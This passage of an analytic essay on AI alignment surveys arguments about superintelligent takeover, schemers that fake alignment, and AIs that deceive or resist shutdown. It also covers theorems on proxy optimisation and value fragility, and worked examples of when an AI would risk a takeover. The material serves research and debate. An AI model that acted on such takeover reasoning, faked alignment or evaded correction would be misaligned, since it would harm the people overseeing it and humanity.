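Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As Carlsmith summarises it, current training methods produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour. The world that would best satisfy these drives contains almost nothing that people value, and a superintelligence could take over and create it.

The agent that kept collecting useless keys is a small example of the first step. The book argues that such a system would want to take over because at least one of its many drives is likely to be open-ended, so it could always do slightly better with a little more matter and energy. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, concludes that superintelligence built with anything like today's understanding would probably cause human extinction.

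Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will have strange drives, but he doubts that strangeness is enough to cause disaster. He points out that language models learn early, from human writing, what honesty and helpfulness mean, whereas evolution could not have aimed human motives at genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently. He adds that when AI systems have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task. He thinks that anyone who counts bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier.

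Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), partly shares this view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he judges most current models to be pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

A strange motive can also be close enough to the intended one. Carlsmith imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference matters only if one of those cases comes up and leads to something terrible. Similarly, image classifiers misclassify altered pictures that would fool no human, yet they recognise most new pictures of cats.

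He thinks rejecting a forbidden action is like recognising a cat, while shaping the whole future is like producing the most catlike image possible, which strains the concept much more. He grants the pessimists' separate claim that a future shaped by slightly wrong values would not be worth much.

His reply works best for systems of intermediate ability. One open-ended drive need not determine what a system does if its other motives count against taking power and an attempt might fail. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a system so capable that it could take power with almost no effort or risk. The example with the 95 percent threshold shows how the same motives can support either conclusion.

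### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

For Carlsmith, then, the important thing is whether good behaviour survives the step from safe inputs to dangerous ones. His essay on safe motivations divides the task into four parts:

1. Get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, and judge accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking.
3. Learn enough about how such systems generalise to be confident that it will also follow instructions on dangerous inputs.
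4. Give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour.

He expects the fourth to be the easiest, since an instruction-following system would understand that sabotage or a takeover would violate its instructions. He is most worried about the second, because a skilled schemer would look just like a safe system.

Suppose the first two parts have succeeded, so the system follows instructions on every safe input anyone has tried and isn't trying to mislead anybody. It could still misbehave on dangerous inputs. Real opportunities for power might tempt it in a way that smaller ones did not. Its good behaviour might prove shallow once it has new options, or further thought might change its ethics or its concepts. There may also be causes nobody has thought of.

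Developers could at least study these problems without interference. Carlsmith gives a deliberately silly example of an AI that has learned not to press a button that would give it extra computing power, although pressing it would help with nearly every task. The AI has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, and the developers want to know whether it will press the button when it does. They can leave fans of several other teams out of training and check that the AI still doesn't press the button when it first meets them. If it doesn't, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

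The example works because one group of fans is much like another. A real opportunity to take power may be unlike anything developers can safely imitate, and Carlsmith accepts that some move into untested conditions may be unavoidable.

He mainly hopes that the step can be small. He suggests making a system more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then testing it again before giving it any. He compares this to giving a kind person the chance to rob you, which is less worrying than if you first gave them a drug that transforms their mind. If developers can keep checking a system's work as they use it, dangerous inputs may even look the same to it as those it is still training on. The first system has to refuse to begin an unlimited growth in its own intelligence without permission, and then help people make the next system safe, but it doesn't have to stay safe through such growth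 itself.

This counters the assumption that the step must be enormous, but each safeguard depends on developers holding back a more capable system until they have tested it, even if a competitor does not. The plan also requires them to know which inputs are dangerous, which becomes harder as systems find options that people have missed. Carlsmith himself calls relying on powerful systems with strange motives extremely scary, and says people should try very hard not to bet on it.

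### Christiano's assessment in November 2026

Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, thought AI systems might surpass their overseers very soon. In an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow down. He thought the risk of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity in that year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. These are personal estimates, but Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, so he knows the standard methods well.

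According to Patel's summary, he expects fixes for reward hacking and better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Better graders might help for a while and then stop, because they catch more bad work only as long as the people and systems behind them can tell good work from bad.

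The remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution while AI progress is accelerating. Carlsmith also places much of his hope in this. People would then have to judge whether the proposed solution was sound, perhaps within months and with help from the systems it was meant to control. Christiano doubts that people could slow AI progress at that stage if they needed more time, partly because rivals might steal the technology. He therefore wants developers to slow down now, until they have what they would need to slow down later.

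## How small an error in the target is enough to cause disaster?

If people may get only one attempt at a superintelligent system, they need to know how close its target must be to the right one. Answers in published theorems range from "fairly close" to "perfect", mainly because the theorems use different measures of closeness. A proxy is safe to maximise if its error is small in every case, but a large error in just one of a million cases may make it unsafe, even if the proxy is exactly right in all the others.

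### Small errors everywhere

Suppose the proxy U and the true value V both score every possible state of the world from 0 to 100, and the two scores never differ by more than ε. Let p be the state with the highest proxy score, which the system picks, and let v be the state that is truly best. Then:

1. V(p) ≥ U(p) − ε, because the scores differ by at most ε at p.
2. U(p) ≥ U(v), because no state has a higher proxy score than p.
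3. U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε, because the scores differ by at most ε at v.

Together these give V(p) ≥ V(v) − 2ε. If the proxy is never off by more than 3 points, the state the system picks is worth at most 6 points less than the best one, whether it chooses from four states or from every state the universe could be in. The loss can reach 6 if the proxy scores a state worth 90 and a state worth 84 both at 87, and the system picks the one worth 84.

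Greater intelligence doesn't weaken this guarantee, and neither does a wider option space. Heavy-tailed errors escape it only because they have no maximum size.

An agent can make a small mistake at every step, and over a long sequence of decisions these mistakes can add up to a large loss. Agents often discount the future, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) shows that if an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated long-run value, and every estimate is within ε of the truth, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) compared with acting optimally. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ is 0.999, the most an agent can earn is 1,000. Estimates within one point of the truth then guarantee only that the loss is at most 2,000, which is more than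 the agent could lose anyway.

Singh and Yee also warn that an agent can fail completely while losing few points. If its only task is to reach a goal worth 1 point, the goal is 50 steps away and γ is 0.9, then the agent loses about 0.005 points by never reaching it.

### Small errors on average

Developers can't check a proxy in every state, so at best they know its average error on a sample. Suppose there are a million states, of which the best is worth 99 and the worst is worth 0. The proxy is right about all of them except the worst, which it scores at 100. Its average error is one ten-thousandth of a point, and a random test of 1,000 states would miss the flaw 99.9 percent of the time. Yet a system that maximises the proxy would choose the worst state. If the tests cover only some kinds of state, a proxy with a perfect result could still be wrong by any amount in the others.

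An average can still support a guarantee if the system stays close to the outcomes behind that average. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a system loses at most

2σ√C

compared with the best policy under the same restriction. Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy's error across a reference set of outcomes, and C limits the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far a policy's outcomes may depart from that set. For a system that chooses at random from the top fraction q of outcomes, C is 1/q − 1. In the example with a million states, σ is 0.1. A system that chooses from the top tenth loses at most 0.6 points. For one that insists on the single top scorer, the limit is about 200 points, twice the length of the scale. Quantilisers, a proposed alternative to maximisers, rely on the same idea.

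Some researchers have tried to measure the distance between two reward functions with one number. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, for instance if one is double the other. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. EPIC limits how much an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward, but it depends on which situations the researchers choose to compare. *STARC* (2023) extends the guarantee from optimal policies to any pair of policies. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards rank policies in nearly the same order when their STARC distance is near 0, and in nearly the opposite order when it is near 1. A large distance also guarantees that the worst-case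 loss is large. Calculating either distance requires knowing the true reward, so researchers can use them to compare methods on invented tasks but not to certify a system whose true objective nobody can write down.

### Leaving something out

A proxy can be accurate in everything it measures and still omit something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares this to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. In the paper's model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but a robot's proxy counts only some of them. Every attribute uses up limited resources and has a lowest possible level.

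They prove that if the robot's changes to the world settle into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. If one were not, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the robot's score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, since community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

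Suppose the system starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality, the two measured attributes, and 6 each of variety and well-being, for a total of 16, and that no attribute can fall below zero. As the system moves resources towards the measured attributes, the total can rise to 20, with 5 units of all four attributes. It then continues until it has about 7.1 units of each measured attribute and none of the others, and the total drops to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's run of the example, the value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

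In this version the loss has a limit, because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Their condition is that for every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. If the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then with any incomplete proxy the robot ends up below any given level of value, however low. Diminishing returns are a typical cause. Each further unit of a measured attribute does less good or takes more resources, while the robot keeps giving up something the proxy ignores to get it.

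The proof depends heavily on the assumption that each attribute requires its own resources. If good engagement required a healthy community, cutting well-being would free no resources. Many useful proxies work because of links like this. Economic growth, for example, depends on human workers. If AI replaced most human labour, that link would weaken and the world would come closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

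### The starting point matters

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) accepts the theorem about omitted attributes but argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail.

He imagines that people value happiness x and beauty y equally, so the true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of x or beauty takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best achievable state has about 3.32 units of each, for a true value of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy counts only x. A system that maximises the proxy ends with no beauty, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and the true value are both about 4.25.

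The table shows two starting points. The third column assumes that the system uses up spare resources before it cuts beauty.

| Start (x, y) | True value at the start | Highest true value on the way | True value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

If the system starts at (3, 3), people end up much worse off. If it starts at (2, 2), they end up slightly better off. On the way, though, the system passes through a state worth 6, then gives up two units of beauty to gain a last quarter unit of happiness.

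Neth calls the compactness condition too weak because it holds in both cases and so can't be used to distinguish them. It guarantees that the outcome would be worse if beauty could fall far enough, but here beauty can't fall below zero.

The condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than some level u, then the set of feasible states worth at least u contains every feasible state. That set has no lower bound, so it is not compact. In the model, a state is feasible however low its attributes go, because their minimum levels are a separate constraint. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all the states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. The proxy still leads to the same bad state, but the condition no longer holds.

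He proposes two conditions in its place:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state that is truly best, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches the best state.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and any affordable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they were.

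In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, (3, 3) and (2, 2). Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3), because no state reachable from there without beauty is worth more than 4.25. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, not an exact scale of value, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best.

Neth also calculates that pursuing the proxy loses about 2.4 units from either start compared with the best possible state, so it would be worth sacrificing up to that much to discover and pursue the true value instead. Compared with the status quo, pursuing the proxy loses 1.75 units from (3, 3) but gains 0.25 from (2, 2).

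Actual Balance is the more useful condition, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. It requires that removing some feature the proxy omits would leave people worse off than they are now, and the earlier theorem already shows that such features get removed. Neth defends the condition by arguing that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. A university department that counts publications might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in return for more of them, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing all significance. This defence is convincing for the things people care about most, but someone who applies it to a particular proxy still has to show that the proxy omits one of them. The results also describe only where the process ends, not how soon the harm begins.

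### One wrong rating at a railway junction

Including everything people value in the target doesn't solve the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a system with unlimited power pursues a proxy that has passed a strict test of closeness to human values.

They define an optimiser as a rule that takes a proxy, a starting set of probabilities for the states of the world and a level of power k, and returns new probabilities. It must have four properties:

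1. At zero power, the probabilities don't change.
2. More power never lowers the expected proxy value.
3. As power grows without limit, the system becomes almost certain to end in a state whose proxy value is close to the maximum.
4. The expected proxy value approaches the maximum too. (If proxy values have upper and lower limits, this follows from the third property and vice versa.)

The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies the probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the state's proxy value, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

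Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited power drives expected human value to its minimum for every optimiser and every starting set of probabilities. They also define partial catastrophes, in which human value ends at or below some chosen level.

Their simplest example is a junction where an AI system controls two switches and two trains are approaching. If both trains turn, they crash.

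| Train 1 | Train 2 | Human value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight | Turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turns | Straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Turns | Turns | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states. Suppose a Boltzmann optimiser starts with all four equally likely. The chance of a crash is 25 percent when the optimiser's power, k, is 0, 70 percent when k is 10, and over 99 percent when k is 50.

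Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect (a value of 1), a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever the test allows even one wrong state. To rule this out, developers must therefore guarantee that the proxy has no errors. At this junction, that means an error rate below 1 in 4. With n switches there are 2ⁿ states, so ten switches require an error rate below 1 in 1,024, and twenty require one below about 1 in a million.

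A proxy can have more errors without being catastrophic if people would be perfectly happy with many of the states. A catastrophic proxy must misrate every perfect state, since otherwise some optimiser could settle on one, and it must also overrate the worst state. If 1,000 of the million or so states with twenty switches are perfect, a catastrophic proxy needs at least 1,001 errors, or about 1 in 1,000. A proxy with fewer errors could still lead some optimisers to a poor outcome. This version of the theorem requires human ratings to take at least three different values.

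All of this is consistent with the 2ε bound. The railway proxy misrates only one state, but by the full length of the scale. If developers could guarantee that no rating was off by more than 0.05, the state the system chose would be at most 0.1 worse than the best one. The system would then have to send both trains straight on, because the next-best state is worse by 0.2.

### A spike that tests miss

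Most real quantities vary continuously, so Cross and colleagues also consider a world described by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Human value and the proxy both vary continuously from 0 to 1. To pass the test, the proxy must be within α of human value in all but a small fraction (less than β) of randomly sampled states. They prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass for any α and β above zero.

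The proof constructs a proxy that passes the test but has its single highest point at the worst possible state. It starts with human value itself and trims the extremes slightly, so that no state scores quite 0 or 1. It then adds a narrow spike that reaches 1 at the worst state, and a matching dip to 0 somewhere else to keep the same range. However strict the test is, the spike can be made narrow enough for the proxy to pass.

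If there were a limit on how steeply the proxy could rise, the spike would have a minimum width, and a strict enough test would exclude it. This helps a great deal when one or two numbers describe the world. But when there are twenty, a region one tenth as wide as the whole space in each direction fills only one part in 10²⁰ of it, so random sampling would almost never land there.

The paper's last result concerns a proxy that increases with every attribute people care about, but may weigh them differently than people do. Optimising such a proxy leads to a state where more of one attribute would mean less of another. Cross and colleagues prove that whenever attributes have limits, the proxy could lead to any such state, including the one people like least. In their example, an AI system that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but might spend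 its whole budget on huge numbers of meals that satisfy nobody.

This test is much less strict than it sounds, because it allows any weights. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, a proxy that gives beauty half its proper weight leads the system to a state worth 6.47, only 3 percent below the best. The loss rises to 24 percent if beauty gets a tenth of its proper weight, and to 36 percent if it is omitted. Listing the right values is therefore not enough to avoid a large loss, but roughly correct weights are enough in this example.

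### Counting bits

Closeness can also mean how little of the target's description is wrong, and by that measure a tiny error can be disastrous. *Formalizing the fragility of values* notes that putting a minus sign in front of a target changes about one bit of its description and produces the worst possible result. By contrast, slightly changing the numbers in a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function moves its lowest point only slightly.

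Marklund and colleagues ask how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the value of acting at random and the lower value of competently pursuing a random goal. For example, a humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

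Under their assumptions, a safe proxy needs at least

D/a

bits. D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. The number a is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the worlds it might find itself in and taken for the most achievable outcome. Dividing by a matters because describing one safe outcome is no use if the system can't reach it. The designers need a list of alternatives, and if each has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the list must be about a million entries long.

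For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries, which would make the task hopeless. But the formula can also give modest answers. If the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline for pursuing a random goal, including an allowance for variation, is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the requirement is about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photo. The pessimistic answer comes from assuming that safe outcomes are extremely rare among the outcomes a system might produce.

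The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes within a cluster share a value but the clusters are still independent of one another. Human values are more regular than that, so someone who knows that people hate blackouts can guess how they would feel about a failed water supply. A few general principles could rule out a vast number of clusters at once, so the true requirement may be far smaller.

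### Would training find the disastrous proxy?

Cross and colleagues' theorems show that some disastrous proxies would pass strict tests, but not that training is likely to produce one. They say that the spike in their proof is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned with human values. *Formalizing the fragility of values* takes the middle position that a non-trivial share of the proxies AI systems might actually acquire would lead to catastrophe and a non-trivial share to a good outcome.

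The number of reachable states still affects the odds of disaster. Suppose a proxy has a one-in-a-billion chance of rating any given terrible state above all the good ones, independently for each state. With a million terrible states within reach, the chance of at least one error is 0.1 percent. With a trillion, an error is practically certain, and a system that picks the highest-scoring state will pick a terrible one. With the same error rate, a proxy that is safe for a weak system would therefore be disastrous for one strong enough to reach far more states.

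Real errors aren't independent, though. A network that has learned why one kind of state is terrible will probably rate similar states correctly, while one that hasn't learned this may misrate them all. The probability of disaster therefore depends on which functions training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that training favours simple functions, and there is some evidence that it does. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and a theorist can make the probability of any given proxy as high or low as they like by choosing the language. A useful estimate would have to start from the biases of a particular training method.

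## Would a slightly wrong target cost most of the future's value?

Optimising for a proxy can avoid the worst possible outcome and still produce a future that people would consider nearly worthless. Value fragility is the claim that intense optimisation for slightly wrong values yields a future worth little by the right values.

### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless whatever shapes it has inherited human morals in detail, along with "metamorals", the standards by which people revise their morals. The essay leans on most of his earlier blog posts and doesn't set out its argument in order, but it comes to roughly this:

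1. Human value has several essential parts. Losing any one of them would make the future nearly worthless, even if all the others survived.
2. Most possible minds would lack at least one of these parts, because human evolution produced them and intelligence alone would not.
3. Valuable things come about because something that values them works to create them.
4. If a mind without one of the essential parts controlled the future, nothing would be left that wanted to put the missing part back.

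His best-known example is boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. A mind that had nearly every human value but lacked this one might replay a single highly optimised experience forever.

An intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored, because trying new things is useful only for a while. A listener who cares only about hearing the best song might sample ten thousand songs and then play the best one forever. But people often want a new song even when they suspect it will be worse than their favourite. Yudkowsky regards this taste for novelty as a peculiarity of human evolution and expects most possible minds to lack it.

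He gives two more examples. One mind enjoys the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends but does neither. Another makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He is unsure whether the second is possible. He would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and projects no human could understand, but he expects a future without human values to be dull, like a universe filled with paperclips.

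The first premise is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Yudkowsky thinks that several losses would each ruin the future, not that every loss would. In *In Praise of Boredom*, a companion post, he calls sympathy, boredom and consciousness the three most important human qualities, and says that losing any one would destroy most of the future's expected value. But he adds that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these qualities. Such a species could differ from humans in many other ways, so his examples allow large differences as long as nothing essential is missing.

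### A face without a nose

All of these examples leave something out. Katja Grace, who had questioned the argument in 2019, replied at more length in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" means existential risk). She points out that faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose doesn't look normal. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but a network trained on photographs makes different mistakes. Grace shows eight computer-generated portraits, without picking the best, and says that almost none of the faces on the website they came from are blatantly misshapen. She suspects that the fragility argument made more sense in 2009, when the plan seemed closer to writing human values down by hand.

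She also argues that human values cover a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that region, the result should be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to some other human.

More training data should shrink the distance between human values and the values an AI learns. Grace can't think of a difference that is small enough to survive training but would still be an absolute disaster. For example, she doubts it would be one if an AI valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy. The earlier example of happiness and beauty supports her view, since giving beauty half its proper weight did far less damage than leaving it out.

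Yudkowsky has made a broader claim, which Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky expects that if someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. But a trained network's errors need not resemble random changes to code, which usually break a program.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that an error does little harm if it is small everywhere. They worry about a target that is close to perfect in situations people easily understand but badly wrong elsewhere. If the training data come only from those situations, adding more data will reduce the measured error without correcting the dangerous errors.

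The face example has a similar weakness. A portrait generator produces typical faces, like those it trained on, whereas shaping the whole future is closer to Carlsmith's example of producing the most catlike image. When researchers search, without further constraints, for the image that most strongly activates part of a recognition network, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns. Grace's analogy is therefore better evidence about systems that imitate good behaviour than about systems that maximise a target.

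Other critics object that "distance" has no fixed meaning, because two plans that seem alike to a person may be far apart in a network's internal representation. Defenders of Grace's position reply that networks trained on richer data will probably learn much the same concept of a tree as people have. Such networks may also learn much the same concept of a good life, but this would be harder to check because people have no agreed definition to compare it with.

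Grace acknowledges that d could be almost any size if a system only pretends to have the intended values. Training then no longer pulls its real values towards the intended ones. Her objection is strongest for systems that don't pretend and that people can keep correcting. In 2019 she said the outcome depended on whether people could correct slightly misaligned systems faster than those systems gained influence.

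### Slightly different values, taken to the limit

Carlsmith doesn't try to settle whether value is fragile, but he separates several questions that people tend to treat as one. One is whether two people with slightly different characters would come to want the same things after long thought. Another, the question of fragility, is whether a future perfected according to one person's settled values would be worth much by the other's. People would have reason to dread each other's ideal futures only if small differences in character both led to different settled values and, through them, to very different futures. Carlsmith doubts the first condition, at least for small variations on a single person. If AI systems reflected in a similar way, many slightly wrong starting points could lead to the same good values, though nothing guarantees that they would.

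How hard an agent optimises matters too. Someone who wants to raise people's average happiness and someone who wants to raise the total would both cure diseases today, but they would disagree about whether to fill a galaxy with people whose lives are barely pleasant. Agents with similar values tend to choose similar actions until they search a very wide range of options. Agents with very different values diverge much sooner, since even a paperclip maker that optimises weakly produces little that people want. Carlsmith therefore thinks that a paperclip maker may be a misleading model of an AI with slightly odd ideas of honesty and helpfulness.

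Some values are hardly fragile. One argument for fragility implies that a future optimised for slightly wrong values is worth about as much as a random arrangement of matter. People whose main concern is to prevent suffering would find that acceptable, since inanimate matter doesn't suffer. Fragility can also be one-sided. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with a paperclip maximiser's ideal future, but the maximiser would place very little value on a universe with only one paperclip.

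Many powerful agents are not obviously better than one. If none of them shares human values, dividing the universe among makers of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks is no better for people than paperclips alone. Many people still feel that a balance of power would help, and Carlsmith wants the reasons spelled out. One possible reason is that agents who live alongside one another may come to value letting others run their own affairs, which would leave people room for their own projects.

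### Content with one galaxy

Whether two agents' aims conflict also depends on how much each needs. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. Suppose one AI's satisfaction equals its share of those galaxies, while a second AI gets 99 percent of its possible satisfaction from a single galaxy and the last 1 percent in proportion to its share.

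| What the AI gets | Satisfaction of the first AI | Satisfaction of the second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One galaxy | 0.00000000005 | 0.99 |
| Every galaxy | 1 | 1 |

Suppose people, like the first AI, value galaxies in proportion to their number. Any galaxy that AI gains is one they lose, so their satisfaction and the AI's can never total more than 100 percent. People can leave the second AI 99 percent satisfied by giving it one galaxy, which is one part in 20 billion of what they want. If a failed takeover would leave the second AI with nothing, it would risk that galaxy only when it thought success was more than 99 percent likely, whereas the first AI would try at almost any odds.

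The AI stays peaceful only if it gets its galaxy or trusts that it will. Even then, the last 1 percent is an open-ended drive like those described earlier, and it could be reason enough for an AI to take over if it could do so with no effort or risk. Easily satisfied values make a takeover less tempting, but they don't make the result any better for people.

An AI that gives some weight to human values can preserve most of what people want if a small share of resources is enough to provide it. Suppose an AI gives 95 percent weight to its own share of the galaxies and 5 percent to how well things go by human standards. If people also value galaxies in proportion to their number, the AI keeps them all, because a galaxy of its own is worth 19 times as much to it as one given to people. But if a single galaxy gives people 99 percent of what they want, the AI hands one over, because doing so adds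 nearly 0.05 to its overall satisfaction, while losing the galaxy subtracts less than one ten-billionth.

Carlsmith adds that the AI must know how to be kind to people effectively, without mixing in its own tastes. So an AI with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare might still arrange that galaxy badly. It would need to know much less if it let people run the galaxy themselves.

### Other people's ideal futures

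In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies the fragility argument to human beings. If any small difference in values ruins a future under extreme optimisation, most people should find each other's ideal futures worthless. Some of his friends have no objection to endlessly repeated bliss, or to a machine that supplies perfect experiences without contact with reality. Yudkowsky treats both as the loss of nearly everything. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might define the best kind slightly differently, and each might then fill the galaxies with something the others thought worthless.

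Taken further, the argument implies that people should distrust their own future selves, since reading a book or falling in love might shift their values a little. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, and thinks a great many people would produce a future far better than paperclips. But anyone who agrees with him has to explain why the argument fails for humans. Perhaps people's brains and upbringings are similar enough for their values to converge on reflection, but that is an empirical claim that needs evidence. It also raises the question of whether AI systems trained on human writing might be similar enough too.

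Carlsmith also observes that people have never had to find out what others would do with unlimited power, because laws, checks and balances, and limits on each person's strength have kept anyone from having it. He suggests that the alignment problem is therefore partly about the balance of power, though this is little comfort if AI upsets that balance.

One commenter on the essay objects that if adding powerful beings with different values always harmed those already here, ordinary population growth would harm them too, and it doesn't seem to. The comparison is partly fair, but new people depend on existing people and trade with them, while AI systems might eventually need to do neither.

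### How much could a near miss lose?

MacAskill and Moorhouse come close to accepting the uncomfortable conclusion. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve a value of 1, and they call a future "mostly-great" if it is worth more than 0.5. They define these values by gambles. If a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than getting some other future for certain, that other future is worth less than 0.5.

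MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a future many people would call close to ideal could still lack most of the value that was possible, because of a single mistake its inhabitants might never notice. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war, minimal suffering and a restored natural world.

For example, some philosophers hold that only conscious experience makes a life go well, while others also count knowledge and friendship. Today both groups can agree on giving people money, education and health care. An advanced civilisation could create beings that feel constant bliss and do nothing else. The first group might consider a universe of such beings nearly perfect, while the second might consider it the loss of almost everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse find similar risks in decisions about the rights of digital minds, the size of the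 population and the ownership of other star systems.

They illustrate the danger with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product averages 2⁻ᴺ, which halves with each added factor. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5 percent of futures are worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

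The model's average is low largely because it assumes the five factors are independent. If a single quality, such as a society's wisdom, set all five at the same level, the average future would be worth 1/6, more than five times as much. The model also lets any one factor ruin everything by itself, so it assumes something like Yudkowsky's first premise and can't be used as evidence for it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls the model a major mistake because it leaves out futures of negative value, which people could easily produce.

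A second argument is about which moral views would count common-sense utopia as mostly great. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse think using every galaxy wouldn't be enough either, because they expect the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others. Their evidence for this is suggestive at most. In one preliminary survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

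Many views that put a ceiling on value are just as demanding as views without one. Suppose good and bad things count separately on matching scales, with good things scoring at most 1 and bad things at worst −1, and that one star system of common-sense utopia scores 0.5. If a civilisation spreads over 10²² stars and one part in 10²² goes badly, the result is a whole star system of misery, which scores −0.5. The total then can't exceed 0.5, so the future doesn't count as mostly great.

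Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this result but creates another odd one. Adding one happy star system to a universe with a million galaxies of horrors, and just enough good to balance them, would take that universe from worthless to mostly great.

Nobody knows which of these views is right, and the estimated loss from a slightly wrong target depends heavily on how we average over them. If we are equally confident in three views on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, its average value is about 0.53. But this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on each view. Other ways of comparing the views give much more weight to the one on which value has no ceiling.

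A low number on this scale need not mean a bleak future. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing such futures as barren, because even today's world with all its harm and pain removed might be worth only a tiny fraction of the best. Yudkowsky predicts a dull universe with almost nothing of worth in it, whereas the future that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could be wonderful to live in and still fall far short of the best. An AI with slightly wrong values might lead to their kind of future without leading to Yudkowsky's.

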